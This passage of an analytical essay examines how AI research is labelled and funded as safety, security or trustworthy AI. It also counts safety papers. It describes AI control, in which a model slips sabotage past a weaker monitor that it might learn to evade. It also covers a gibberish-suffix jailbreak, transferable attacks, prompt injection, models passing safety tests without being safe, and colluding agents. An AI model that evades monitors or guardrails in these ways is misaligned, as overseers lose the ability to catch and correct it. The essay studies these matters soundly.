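Kolter's group has changed its subject more than the other three. He joined Carnegie Mellon in about 2013. The university's profile *Zico Kolter*, from about 2017, described his research as computational approaches to sustainable energy and the machine learning and control problems that arise there. A few years later he was training image models that could provably resist certain adversarial inputs. A change of audience can't explain this shift, because the research questions themselves were different.

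Zico Kolter began using the word "safer" when he changed subject. In L4DC's *Zico Kolter*, a conference biography from his time as an assistant professor, he wrote that much of his group's work aimed to make deep learning "safer, more robust, and more explainable". He was also chief scientist of AI research at the Bosch Center for AI, which funded much of the group's research. His company profile, Bosch Center for AI's *Zico Kolter*, described the same work as being about systems "we can truly trust". Open Philanthropy contributed $330,000 over three years for his research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", a phrase it had also used for Madry. The foundation wrote the page about the grant, and Carnegie Mellon staff reviewed it before publication.

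In 2023 Kolter and his colleagues published the automated attack that adds gibberish to a dangerous question. Wong, Kolter's former doctoral student, meant his typos to stop this kind of attack. When Carnegie Mellon University announced Kolter's appointment as head of its machine learning department in June 2024, it said the attack showed that people could circumvent the models' "safeguards". In *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, its announcement of the 2025 award, the university said the attack circumvented "AI safety guardrails" and that Kolter's work had "long focused on the safety and robustness of AI systems".

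"Long" is fair if it means since Kolter turned to robustness, but his earlier energy research does not fit it. An older biography by Kolter lists "robustness, LLM security" among his topics (an LLM is a large language model). The biography on Schmidt Sciences' *Zico Kolter* has almost the same sentence, with "AI safety" added before "robustness". But for a 2024 lecture series, ThinkND's *Meet the Speaker* described his methods as "robust and rigorous" and did not mention safety.

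The award is for research on adversarial transfer, which occurs when an attack developed on one model also works on another. Transfer lets an attacker develop an attack on a model whose internal numbers are public, then use it against a company's hosted model without seeing inside that model. Kolter planned to train several language models and measure how well attacks transfer between them. *J. Zico Kolter*, an online bibliography, lists an October 2025 paper on the transfer of these gibberish strings. The paper's subject is adversarial security, regardless of the name of the programme that funded related work.

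*D-REX*, a paper from the month before, presents a benchmark for detecting deceptive reasoning in language models. Researchers who worry about catastrophe have a particular reason to want such a test, though it may be just as useful against ordinary fraud. Among these papers, the benchmark is the clearest sign that Kolter's group is also working on problems from the catastrophic-risk agenda.

Kolter has also chosen the label himself. His 2025 conference talk, *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, covered jailbreaks by "bad actors" and safety measures during a model's first stage of training. His group therefore provides some evidence for all three explanations. The research changed first, from energy to robustness, and to some extent again with language models and deception. The audience affected which adjective came first. The change from "safeguards" to "AI safety guardrails" could show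 that the meaning of "safety" had broadened at Carnegie Mellon, but the second announcement was about a safety award, so the occasion may explain the change just as well.

### Labels, senses and evidence

| Group | Labels used | Sense that the two works fit | Main type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | Safe and trustworthy, later also beneficial and responsible | Reluplex: safety engineering. Mental health benchmarks: safety in the broad sense of preventing harm | Mathematical proof; benchmark scores |
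| Penn's ASSET Center | Safe, explainable and trustworthy | Typo defence: adversarial security. Shortcuts: trustworthy AI (reliability) | Attack success rates; analysis of how models compute |
| Li's group, Illinois | Secure and trustworthy; "safety" in the 2025 announcement | DecodingTrust: trustworthy AI. Federated learning: adversarial security | Benchmark scores; calculated bounds on an attacker |
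| Kolter's group, Carnegie Mellon | Robust and safer, also "security"; "AI safety" in the 2025 announcement | Transfer of attacks: adversarial security. *D-REX*: partly catastrophic-risk safety | Attack success rates; benchmark scores |

None of the groups presents itself mainly as a security group, although three of them have a paper in the table that is clearly security work. Li's lab comes closest, because of its name. Similarly, the two projects that received awards in 2025 both study attacks, but their universities announced them as safety work.

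The wording of those two announcements probably came from the funder. Adams quoted Schmidt Sciences on science "critical to understanding the safety properties of AI systems", and Carnegie Mellon used the same words without quotation marks. University press officers often work from a funder's press release, so the grant applications would be better evidence than a headline of how a professor sees her field. If Li wrote about threat models in her proposal and hardly mentioned safety, the label came from the programme. If she argued that red-teaming would help to keep powerful agents under control, she had at least adapted her reasons to the programme.

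Within a few months in 2026, Sanmi Koyejo was a faculty affiliate of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, led a laboratory called Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, and was head of AI at Li's security company. That is too short a time for a change in his research or in the meanings of the words to explain the different labels.

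## Alignment research funded as security and as trustworthy AI

Funders change their labels too. Schmidt Sciences moved Bo Li's project from "AI Safety Science" to "Science of Trustworthy AI" without changing its description. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Both organisations fund alignment research, but someone who knew only the new names would probably expect the institute to fund defences against attackers, and Schmidt Sciences to fund work on the properties in NIST's list, such as privacy and fairness.

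### The British institute's new name

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or make images of child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

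In the same press release the government ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. McKeon (2025), in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, reported this as a cut. Kyle disagreed, saying that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) maintained that the new name fitted the priorities the team had always had. It is doubtful that the priorities had always been the same, because the government's founding paper for the institute listed societal impacts among its priorities for testing. It is less clear how much work on bias the institute had been doing. Kyle told Parliament that other parts of his department dealt with bias, for example through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

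In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle argued that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. This argument works better for free speech than for bias, because a scientist can send a model a thousand pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often it ranks one name higher, without deciding what the law should do about it. Choosing which risks are the most serious is also partly a political judgement, and Kyle expected the institute to work from such a judgement.

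The change came when "safety" had lost favour with both governments. That month, Axios reported, the UK and the US declined to sign a Paris AI summit declaration that emphasised "inclusive" and "ethical" development. Chris Sestito, head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios he worried that people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship.

"Security" in the institute's name refers to the country's security. Kyle said the tests concerned risks to the British people, their way of life, and the sovereignty and stability behind it. Adversarial security usually means protecting the AI system. A customer who tricks an online shop's chatbot into promising him a car for £1 has attacked the system without endangering the country. A chatbot that helps a terrorist with a nerve agent endangers the country even if nobody has tampered with the chatbot.

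Governments already treat pandemics as a threat to national security, even though no enemy is involved, so it is reasonable for them to treat a loss of control over AI in the same way. Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". In his statement to Parliament he repeated a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute dropped the word "safety" but kept much of what researchers on catastrophic risk mean by it.

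In June 2026 the AI Security Institute still had that name on the government's website, although it had moved from Kyle's old department to the Cabinet Office. Its stated mission was to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and the mission statement used neither "safety" nor "security".

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center's tasks still included testing whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, but its name, unlike the British institute's, suggests help for industry rather than security work.

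### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, five months after its change of name, Britain's AI Security Institute launched a grant programme, the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes alignment research as the search for ways to build AI that does what people intend, causes no unintended harm and stays "under human oversight and control". By February 2026 the institute had chosen its first 60 grants, and new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other partners included Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences, and the Canadian and Australian governments' institutes, which both still had "AI Safety" in their names.

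More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. The institute shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and asked expert reviewers to assess the full proposals. About one in 13 applicants won a grant. The winners came from mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as machine learning.

The institute picked out three projects to show the range of the work. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a system that tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The designers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should give it fewer aims of its own to hide.

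The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. One example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who thinks a painting is worth £500 should then bid £500, because a lower bid might lose him a bargain and a higher one might make him overpay. Bergemann and Morris want principled rules of this kind for governing AI systems. They are also studying memory, because developers can make an AI system forget, which an employer cannot do with an employee. A system that could not remember earlier tests might find it harder to recognise the next one.

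Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make training more predictable. Many settings of a model's internal numbers can fit the training data about equally well. Standard methods settle on one, and researchers find it hard to predict which. Silverstein helped develop Energy Conserving Descent, a method meant to reach solutions according to a known probability distribution. Researchers could then estimate how likely training is to produce a particular kind of model. The team will test the method at a larger scale and see whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions when simpler, misaligned ones are available.

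None of these projects starts from the threat of an attacker or a hostile state. The partners also described the programme in different ways. When Schmidt Sciences (2025) joined, it announced a plan to make AI "safe, secure and aligned with human values", and in the same announcement Kyle said he hoped for "more trustworthy" AI. Zico Kolter, who sits on the project's advisory board, came closest to connecting the research with the institute's new name. He said the goal of alignment was to prevent AI systems from taking actions that put "our collective security" at risk.

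### Treating the model as the attacker

Alignment researchers can also borrow from adversarial security by treating the AI model as the attacker in a threat model, an approach called AI control. They assume that the model might be hostile, without having to believe that it is, and ask how much harm it could do before somebody noticed. A red team makes a capable model try to slip faults into its work, and a blue team tries to catch them using limited human checking and a weaker model that it trusts.

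Suppose a company's model writes 1,000 programs a day and its engineers have time to read 20. If they choose at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of reading a particular sabotaged program. Now suppose a weaker model ranks the programs by how suspicious they look, and a sabotaged program lands among the top 20 in 60 per cent of cases. If the company's model sabotages one program on each of three days, and the three outcomes are independent, the chance that the engineers miss all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent. The company has a good defence against repeated sabotage, but a single act would still succeed 40 per cent of the time, which may be too often if one act could do great damage.

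The 60 per cent figure also depends on how good the red team was. A capable model might learn what the weaker one flags as suspicious and avoid it, as in an adaptive attack. Schmidt Sciences lists this among the open questions in its 2026 research agenda, where it asks how anyone can know that an oversight method will work against failures it has not been tested on.

A security reviewer would immediately recognise this kind of research as security work. But in the three projects the institute chose to feature, "security" describes a government's reason for funding the research rather than the researchers' methods.

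### Weaknesses that the national security sense can leave out

Some researchers who study attacks on machine-learning models worry that the national security sense of "AI security" will push theirs aside. Officials and commentators often use the phrase to mean keeping hostile states from stealing the most advanced companies' models, or preventing the misuse of those models. Policies with these aims protect a company or a country, but they do much less for a bank whose AI assistant obeys instructions hidden in a customer's email.

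Weaknesses of this kind are also hard to repair. If an ordinary program leaks medical records because of a coding error, a programmer can usually fix the error and release a patch. If a language model reveals records it learned in training, its developers may have to retrain it, restrict what it does, or accept the risk. Cybersecurity staff who know only ordinary software may not expect this, and the researchers fear that nobody will pay to teach them if governments concentrate on spies and weapons.

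A second argument draws on the disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Governments wanted a way to read encrypted messages for national security, but criminals could have used any such access too. If governments come to see AI as a strategic asset, they may likewise rush it into use and tolerate its flaws. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, made a related point about the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025). It argued that putting advanced models to military use itself threatens national security because the models have built-in cyber vulnerabilities.

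The British institute's record only partly supports the worry. Kyle told the Munich conference that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks that evade its safeguards, which is a finding about the models themselves. But the institute has more reason to study attacks that would help someone make a weapon than attacks that would help a fraudster get an account number from a bank's assistant. Figures on how public money is divided between these two kinds of research would show whether the worry is justified. So far, the argument rests mostly on the experience of people in the field.

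### From AI Safety Science to the Science of Trustworthy AI

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded the non-profit Schmidt Sciences in 2024. In February 2025 it announced 27 projects worth $10 million in total. According to its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), the researchers would develop methods for testing large language models so that the models were less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, supplied computing power, and OpenAI gave access to its models. The recipients included Bengio, who signed that statement, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is known for his scepticism about what AI can do. The program therefore used "safety" broadly enough to include researchers who disagree about the risk of catastrophe.

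The foundation still called the programme AI Safety Science at the end of July 2025. Its next call, with a deadline in May 2026, used the name Science of Trustworthy AI. There is good evidence that this is the same programme. The programme's page, Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, lists 27 projects on understanding safety, the same number as in the first round, including one on Kolter's subject, attacks that transfer between models. It lists 20 more on inference-time compute, the extra calculation a model does while working out an answer.

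Universities have started using the new name for old awards. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports that Aylin Caliskan won a "2025 Science of Trustworthy AI award" of $300,000 to study motivated reasoning (arguing towards a conclusion one already favours) in language models. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* uses the same name for Atlas Wang's project on making reasoning models forget sensitive knowledge.

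The foundation lists projects titled "Large Language Model Safety in Inference-Time Motivated Reasoning" and "Toward Safe Reasoning: Test-Time Unlearning of Sensitive Knowledge Beyond Final Answers". These are very probably Caliskan's and Wang's projects, but the titles their universities give contain neither "safe" nor "safety".

Schmidt Sciences does not explain the new name on the programme's page, in the call or in the research agenda. The foundation has kept using the word "safety", which weakens the obvious guess that it changed the name because the word had become politically awkward in the United States during 2025. In June 2026 it joined a call for research worth up to $10 million, announced in Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), and Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* presents that call as part of the Science of Trustworthy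 AI programme. The foundation may instead have wanted a name that also covered the benefits of AI, since the main call mentions both controlling risks and enabling "trustworthy deployment", but this is also a guess.

Applicants to the main call expected decisions in summer 2026. As of September, the programme's page listed only projects from earlier rounds.

### The 2026 agenda and NIST's list

The new call offers much larger awards, either up to $1 million or from $1 million to $5 million, for one to three years. Schmidt Sciences is most interested in the larger projects and prefers teams from several laboratories. It wants them to study a few questions in depth.

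Most of these questions concern misalignment. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with a boat-racing game, but the agenda gives equal attention to underspecification, in which several solutions satisfy the training objective and the model learns one that later fails. Suppose a company trains a tutoring program to win its pupils' approval. During training, pupils approve of clear explanations, so "explain clearly" and "please the pupil" earn the same reward. The two goals conflict only when a pupil is confidently wrong and would prefer not to hear it. The agenda calls this proxy collapse. Another of its examples is a model that learns to pass safety tests rather than to be safe.

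For that reason the foundation also wants better tests. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and predictive validity if its results predict what happens in real use. For example, a general-knowledge quiz lacks construct validity as a test of honesty, because a truthful but ignorant model would fail it. Developers can also make a valid test unreliable by training a model to do well on it.

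The third part of the agenda deals with systems that outperform the people who supervise them. One proposal is to divide a task into pieces that a person can check. A supervisor who could not judge a 500-page engineering report might still check each calculation. She could miss a fault in how the parts fit together, however, as NASA did with the Mars Polar Lander. The foundation wants experiments on when such methods work and when they fail, because most earlier work was theoretical. It is also interested in groups of AI agents that might collude to escape supervision.

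Some of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI are central to this agenda, while others are nearly absent.

| NIST characteristic | Place in the 2026 Schmidt Sciences agenda |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Central: whether tests measure the right property and whether good behaviour lasts in new conditions |
| Safe | Central, but mainly as misalignment and failures of oversight |
| Secure and resilient | In scope if it adds to the science of robustness; out of scope if it only finds jailbreaks or builds filters |
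| Accountable and transparent | Mostly out of scope, apart from ways to trace an agent's actions to a person or organisation |
| Explainable and interpretable | In scope within a larger project; projects on interpretability alone go to a separate programme |
| Privacy-enhanced | No section of its own, although an earlier project studies privacy risks among interacting agents |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Out of scope unless the project addresses one of the agenda's questions |

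NIST's list has no separate entry for the oversight of superhuman systems or for collusion among agents. The foundation could defend its use of the word "trustworthy" by arguing that nobody should trust a system without knowing what it will do under pressure, whatever its scores for privacy or fairness. This is a good reason to study misalignment first, but a weaker reason to call the result a science of *trustworthy* AI. NIST regards a system as only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic, and a perfectly aligned hiring program could still carry out a prejudiced employer's wishes.

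The contrast with TRAILS, the institute that NIST helps to fund, is even greater. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) reports on five new projects, including work on safer drones, help for local governments with AI policy, and a certificate in responsible AI for public health. In one, David Broniatowski and Valerie Reyna will use reports of real AI failures to study why people react differently to the same failure, and whether explanations suited to their values restore trust better than technical detail does. This project studies trust directly, but it would have little chance in a Schmidt Sciences call on trustworthy AI, because the agenda is limited to technical research on the systems.

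### What applicants should read besides the title

An applicant learns most from a call's list of excluded topics. For example, the joint call on multi-agent systems has "AI Safety" in its title but excludes defences for individual agents. The exclusion names prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that an AI agent will read. A laboratory with a defence against prompt injection would do better with the "trustworthy" call, provided that its work was more than a filter and explained something general about robustness. The joint call also excludes work whose main contribution is a system that performs better at a task, "regardless of framing", so adding a paragraph about safety to the introduction would not make such work eligible.

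Supporting documents can also change the meaning of an exclusion. The agenda excludes "policy and AI governance" altogether, but in Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the foundation explains that the policy-adjacent work it will not fund is research focused on advocating particular policies or laws. A team measuring how well a legally required test predicts accidents might seem excluded under the agenda but eligible under the FAQ, so it would be sensible to ask the foundation before writing a proposal.

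In its selection criteria, Schmidt Sciences asks for a plausible argument that the research would reduce risks from the most advanced AI. It also publishes the common reasons proposals fail. Some offer a new benchmark without showing that it measures anything relevant, some promise to "explore" a subject without naming an experiment, and some do not explain what anyone would learn if the project failed. Madry's group could easily have met the last requirement, since researchers learn something about a model even when an attack defeats its defence.

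Financial terms may decide whether a university can accept the money. Schmidt Sciences limits indirect costs, which cover buildings and administration, to 10 per cent of the award, and many universities normally charge far more. It will cover the whole cost of a project, whereas UKRI paid 80 per cent for Responsible AI UK. But it usually pays in one-year gifts, with later payments depending on progress, so a laboratory that wants to hire a researcher for three years may have to ask for an exception. Companies can take part in projects but not lead them.

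Earlier awards show how evaluators have applied their rules. An economist could learn from the Alignment Project's list of winners that the AI Security Institute funds research on incentives, which would be hard to guess from its name. Past awards are a less reliable guide after a funder rewrites its agenda. Schmidt Sciences' first round included "Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses" and "Benchmarks for AI Agents and Cybersecurity", but a team proposing similar work in 2026 would first have had to show that it answered one of the new questions.

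## Counting research by its keywords

A funder choosing a name for a programme, or deciding which topics to exclude, may want to know how much research exists on each subject. The easiest way to find out is to search a database for papers with the right words in their titles and abstracts. NIST's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI provides ready-made search terms, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used it within months.

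### Thirteen words in 2.3 million papers

In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) searched AI papers from 2010 to 2021. The title refers to a character in *The Princess Bride* who tells a companion who keeps saying "inconceivable" that the word does not mean what he thinks it means. The three researchers suspected that policymakers and AI researchers were misunderstanding each other in the same way.

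They took their terms from NIST's framework but dropped "valid" and "accurate". Almost every AI researcher aims for accurate results, and a search for "accurate" returned papers on house prices and wildfires. They added "trust", which gave them 13 terms: accountability, bias, explainability, fairness, interpretability, privacy, reliability, resilience, robustness, safety, security, transparency and trust. At least one of these, or a close variant such as "reliable", appeared in the title or abstract of 322,209 of the 2,324,124 AI papers in their database, about 14%.

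Probasco and colleagues warn that they counted papers containing a word, and that some of those papers are about something else. An official who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that one AI paper in seven is about making AI trustworthy. To see how the words were used, the team read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each term, 650 in all.

| Term | Papers that used it roughly as NIST does | Main other use |
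|---|---|---|
| Safety | About half | Using AI to make something else safer, such as a building site or a factory |
| Security | About a third | Using AI to solve security problems, usually in computer networks |
| Reliability | More than half | Using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine |
| Bias | About a third | A technical quantity in machine learning |

One of the safety papers described a system that detects whether people are wearing safety helmets. The system may well prevent injuries, but the paper is not about whether AI is safe. About a third of the safety papers concerned autonomous vehicles, where it is harder to separate using AI to improve safety from making AI itself safe, because a better pedestrian detector does both.

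About half of the security papers applied AI to problems such as cybersecurity, and eight mentioned security only in passing. One of those eight was about monitoring crops, with food security as the motive. That leaves about 17 papers on the security of AI itself, which the Zurich laboratory and others study by attacking models to find their weaknesses.

"Bias" was the most misleading search term. In machine learning, an inductive bias is a built-in assumption that lets a model generalise from its examples, such as the assumption that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a photograph. "Bias" also means a number that a network adds to a unit's total before passing it on. Nearly two-thirds of the 50 papers used the word in one of these senses, and the rest dealt with racial or gender bias or ways of reducing it.

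The executive summary is more favourable than these results. It describes researchers as evenly split over "bias" and lists safety and security among the terms that most of the papers used the way NIST does. A policymaker who read only the summary would overestimate how well the search had worked.

Some keywords worked much better. The great majority of the privacy papers were about protecting people's data, and most of the fairness papers used the word in a sense close to NIST's. Because the error differs from word to word, no single factor can correct the 14%, and comparisons between words are unreliable too. For example, "bias" appears in far more AI papers than "fairness", but that does not show that researchers prefer studying discrimination to studying fairness.

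The hand review is also small. Even if the 50 safety papers were a random sample and 25 of them fitted, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Probasco and colleagues instead chose the most cited papers, and they do not claim that these represent the rest. A paper on helmets may attract fewer citations than a general survey of driverless cars, so the share of unrelated papers could be higher among less cited papers.

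### Ten documents from five governments

The same three researchers then studied how policymakers describe trustworthiness. In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) marked each passage about trustworthiness in ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six concepts appeared in documents from all five countries: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Safety, reliability and robustness were not among them, although they are among the most common of the 13 terms in research.

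The five governments often meant somewhat different things by the six words. The Canadian documents treat fairness as procedural, meaning that an applicant has a right to an impartial decision without undue delay and to be told the reasons. The other four countries include freedom from discrimination in fairness, and only Japan lists the groups to protect, such as those defined by age, gender or religion. A benefits office could give every applicant a prompt hearing and clear reasons while using software that makes more mistakes about women than about men.

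The five countries also differ on explanations. Australia expects developers to explain a system to its users, its creators, lawyers and the public, while Japan leaves this to be decided case by case. Only the UK says that people should be able to discuss a decision with a competent person, and only the United States mentions intellectual property in connection with privacy.

Toney-Wails and colleagues judged that none of these differences was a substantial disagreement and that governments could overcome them. This is plausible for diplomats who want a joint statement. A company that sells the same software in Canada and Japan may find the differences larger, because it has to satisfy both countries' documents.

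The choice of countries also made agreement likely. The researchers began with close allies of the United States because they hoped to inform its diplomacy. All five governments had already accepted the same recommendation on AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The result is therefore weak evidence about how far the United States and China, for instance, mean the same thing by "security".

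Governments and researchers differed more in how often they used each word. Accountability is one of the most common terms in the policy documents, but in 2021 it appeared in 276 AI papers, while reliability appeared in 14,812. Researchers often claim in passing that their method is reliable, which helps explain the larger number.

The smaller figure may partly reflect how the researchers selected AI papers. They used a program trained to recognise AI research from seven subject categories on arXiv, an online archive of papers. The seven include machine learning and robotics, but not computers and society or cryptography and security. The program may therefore have excluded papers on accountability by lawyers or social scientists before the researchers searched for the word.

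### From 2,783 papers to 383

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, asked a narrower question than the Georgetown researchers and read the papers far more closely. They asked which risks AI safety research deals with, because they thought public debate had come to treat the field as the study of existential risk. They feared this would put off researchers who care about safety but doubt the predictions of extinction, and lead them to resist safety measures.

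The search covered two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, Web of Science and Scopus. A paper had to contain a term for AI, such as "machine learning", and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It also needed a word connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "operate". This last condition probably removed few papers, because "model", "data" and "system" also satisfied it.

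The search found 2,666 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then followed citations from 11 influential works, including the 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, to find another 117. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not state a clear need for safe AI as part of their motivation, or applied only to one narrow use. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers, about one in seven.

To map the subject, they used software that links words appearing in the same abstracts. The words fell into four clusters:

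- People and society: trust, accountability, health, and assurance that a system is safe to use.
- Safe reinforcement learning: keeping a system within set limits while it learns.
- Supervised learning: mostly classifying things correctly when the data contain noise, mistakes or unusual cases.
- Adversarial attacks and defences, chiefly for deep neural networks.

They also sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as medical scans in a model's training data that a doctor has mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent rewriting its own code, and contained the few papers directly about existential risk.

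Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that the breadth of this work challenges the idea that AI safety is primarily about existential risk. They propose treating AI safety as a continuation of existing safety research on aircraft, medicines and other technology. They add that existential risk is still an important subject and that their findings are not an argument against studying it.

### How much of the breadth came from the search

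The word "robust" accounts for much of the breadth. Statisticians and engineers have long used it for methods that cope with bad data, whether or not anyone could be hurt. A search that includes it will find many papers on noise and outliers, which formed the largest risk group. If Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had searched for "catastrophic" and "existential" instead, they would have found a narrower field. Their search would have found an article on human extinction and artificial intelligence only if its title, abstract or keywords also included a word such as "safe".

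"Align" probably distorted the result less. It can mean matching two brain scans or matching a system's behaviour to human intentions, but anyone reading the paper can easily tell which is meant. The readers also removed every paper that did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, so a paper on mislabelled scans had to mention safety in some form to stay in. But the readers decided what counted as a safety motive, and someone who thinks of safety as preventing catastrophe would have kept fewer of those papers.

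The search's omissions all make existential risk look like a smaller part of the field than it is. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say that they did not cover the AI Alignment Forum or LessWrong, a similar website. They also acknowledge that they missed many preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and work published by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Following citations recovered only some of the preprints.

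They made their last search on 1 November 2023, just before the number of safety papers grew rapidly. Silva and Oduro counted safety papers at ten leading conferences and found 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. About 85% of the safety papers in their six-year sample appeared after 2023.

The final limit that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh admit is that they added keywords to the papers themselves, which could introduce bias. They think the effect is minimal because they read 383 papers. This is their weakest answer, because reading more papers reduces the effect of occasional slips but would not correct any tendency both readers had to see ordinary reliability research as safety research.

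A weaker version of their conclusion holds. Even without the papers on noisy data, the review includes substantial work on keeping robots and other agents within safe limits, and many of those researchers say safety is their motive. So it is wrong to say that AI safety research deals only with existential risk. The review cannot show what proportion of the field does, because the proportion depends on the search terms. It also cannot settle what the field should include, a question that Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer by considering what the concept is for.

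### Counts that classify papers by content

A language model can judge a paper's subject from its abstract, which avoids some of the problems of searching for single words. Three groups have counted safety research with a trained classifier or language model, and their totals look similar. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do what they are meant to do, with minimal harmful side effects, in real conditions. Its staff labelled sample articles by hand, then trained a classifier to apply the definition. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 met this definition, around 2% of AI research.

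The 2% is far below the 14% from the keyword search, partly because ETO excludes research that uses AI to solve safety problems elsewhere, which accounted for about half of the top safety papers in the earlier review. ETO also excludes most research on privacy. The two figures cover different years and the keyword search had 13 targets, so the gap does not measure the error in either one.

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then checked each paper that matched, which left 6,442. They sorted these by keyword. Papers with only safety terms counted as safety (2,874), and papers with only ethics terms counted as ethics (2,959). The other 609 had both kinds of term and counted as mixed, regardless of the proportion.

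This rule gives odd results when it is applied to authors instead of papers. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, but 51% of the authors with two or more papers were, because one term from the other list in any of their papers was enough to label them mixed. Readers therefore need to know how the label works before they can use these percentages to judge whether researchers cross the divide between safety and ethics.

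Silva and Oduro used language models for the whole classification because the meanings of "alignment" and "bias" depend on context. They counted 2,182 safety papers among 69,290, or about 3%. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874, also about 3% of their starting set. The totals are similar, but the two studies differ in which papers they include.

| Count | Paper on image models and altered photographs | Paper on a helmet detector | Paper on racial bias in a chatbot |
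|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | Counted, under robustness | Counted, under safety | Counted, under bias |
| ETO | Safety | Excluded | Safety |
| Roytburg and Miller | Usually safety | Probably excluded | Usually ethics |
| Silva and Oduro | Reliability, a separate class | Excluded | Ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models |

Madry's papers on altered photographs would therefore count as safety research under ETO's definition but not under Silva and Oduro's. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition because it matches the policies of leading AI companies. When they compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's, the two sets agreed closely on ethics, but their own safety class was narrower. They take this as confirmation that whoever counts the papers has to choose the scope of "safety".

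Safety research is growing quickly by all three counts. ETO's annual count more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. In Silva and Oduro's sample, safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics for the first time. Because each count uses the same definition every year, its growth figures are more reliable than its totals.

Language models also misclassify papers. Silva and Oduro ran a second model over a sample, and the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics 98% of the time, but on whether that subject was one of the paper's main aims only 85% of the time. Most papers passed this second test, so two models that each passed 77% of papers at random would still agree about 65% of the time. When the models disagreed on the second question, one of the researchers read the abstract and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases.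 Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so errors that the models share would go unnoticed.

### What a funder can learn from a keyword count

A keyword count shows how often authors choose a word, and for some purposes that is enough. A government that writes about accountability can see that AI researchers rarely use the word in their abstracts, and might reasonably explain in its next funding call what it wants them to study. A programme officer can also use a keyword search to find candidates for a review panel, since anyone who reads the list will spot irrelevant results such as the helmet papers.

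Growth in a keyword's use is harder to interpret. In 2019 AAAI's main track offered only two of the 13 terms, "explainability" and "security", as official keywords. By 2021 it offered ten, including "safety", "bias" and "fairness". Some researchers may have taken up new subjects in those two years, while others may have used the new keywords to describe the same kind of work.

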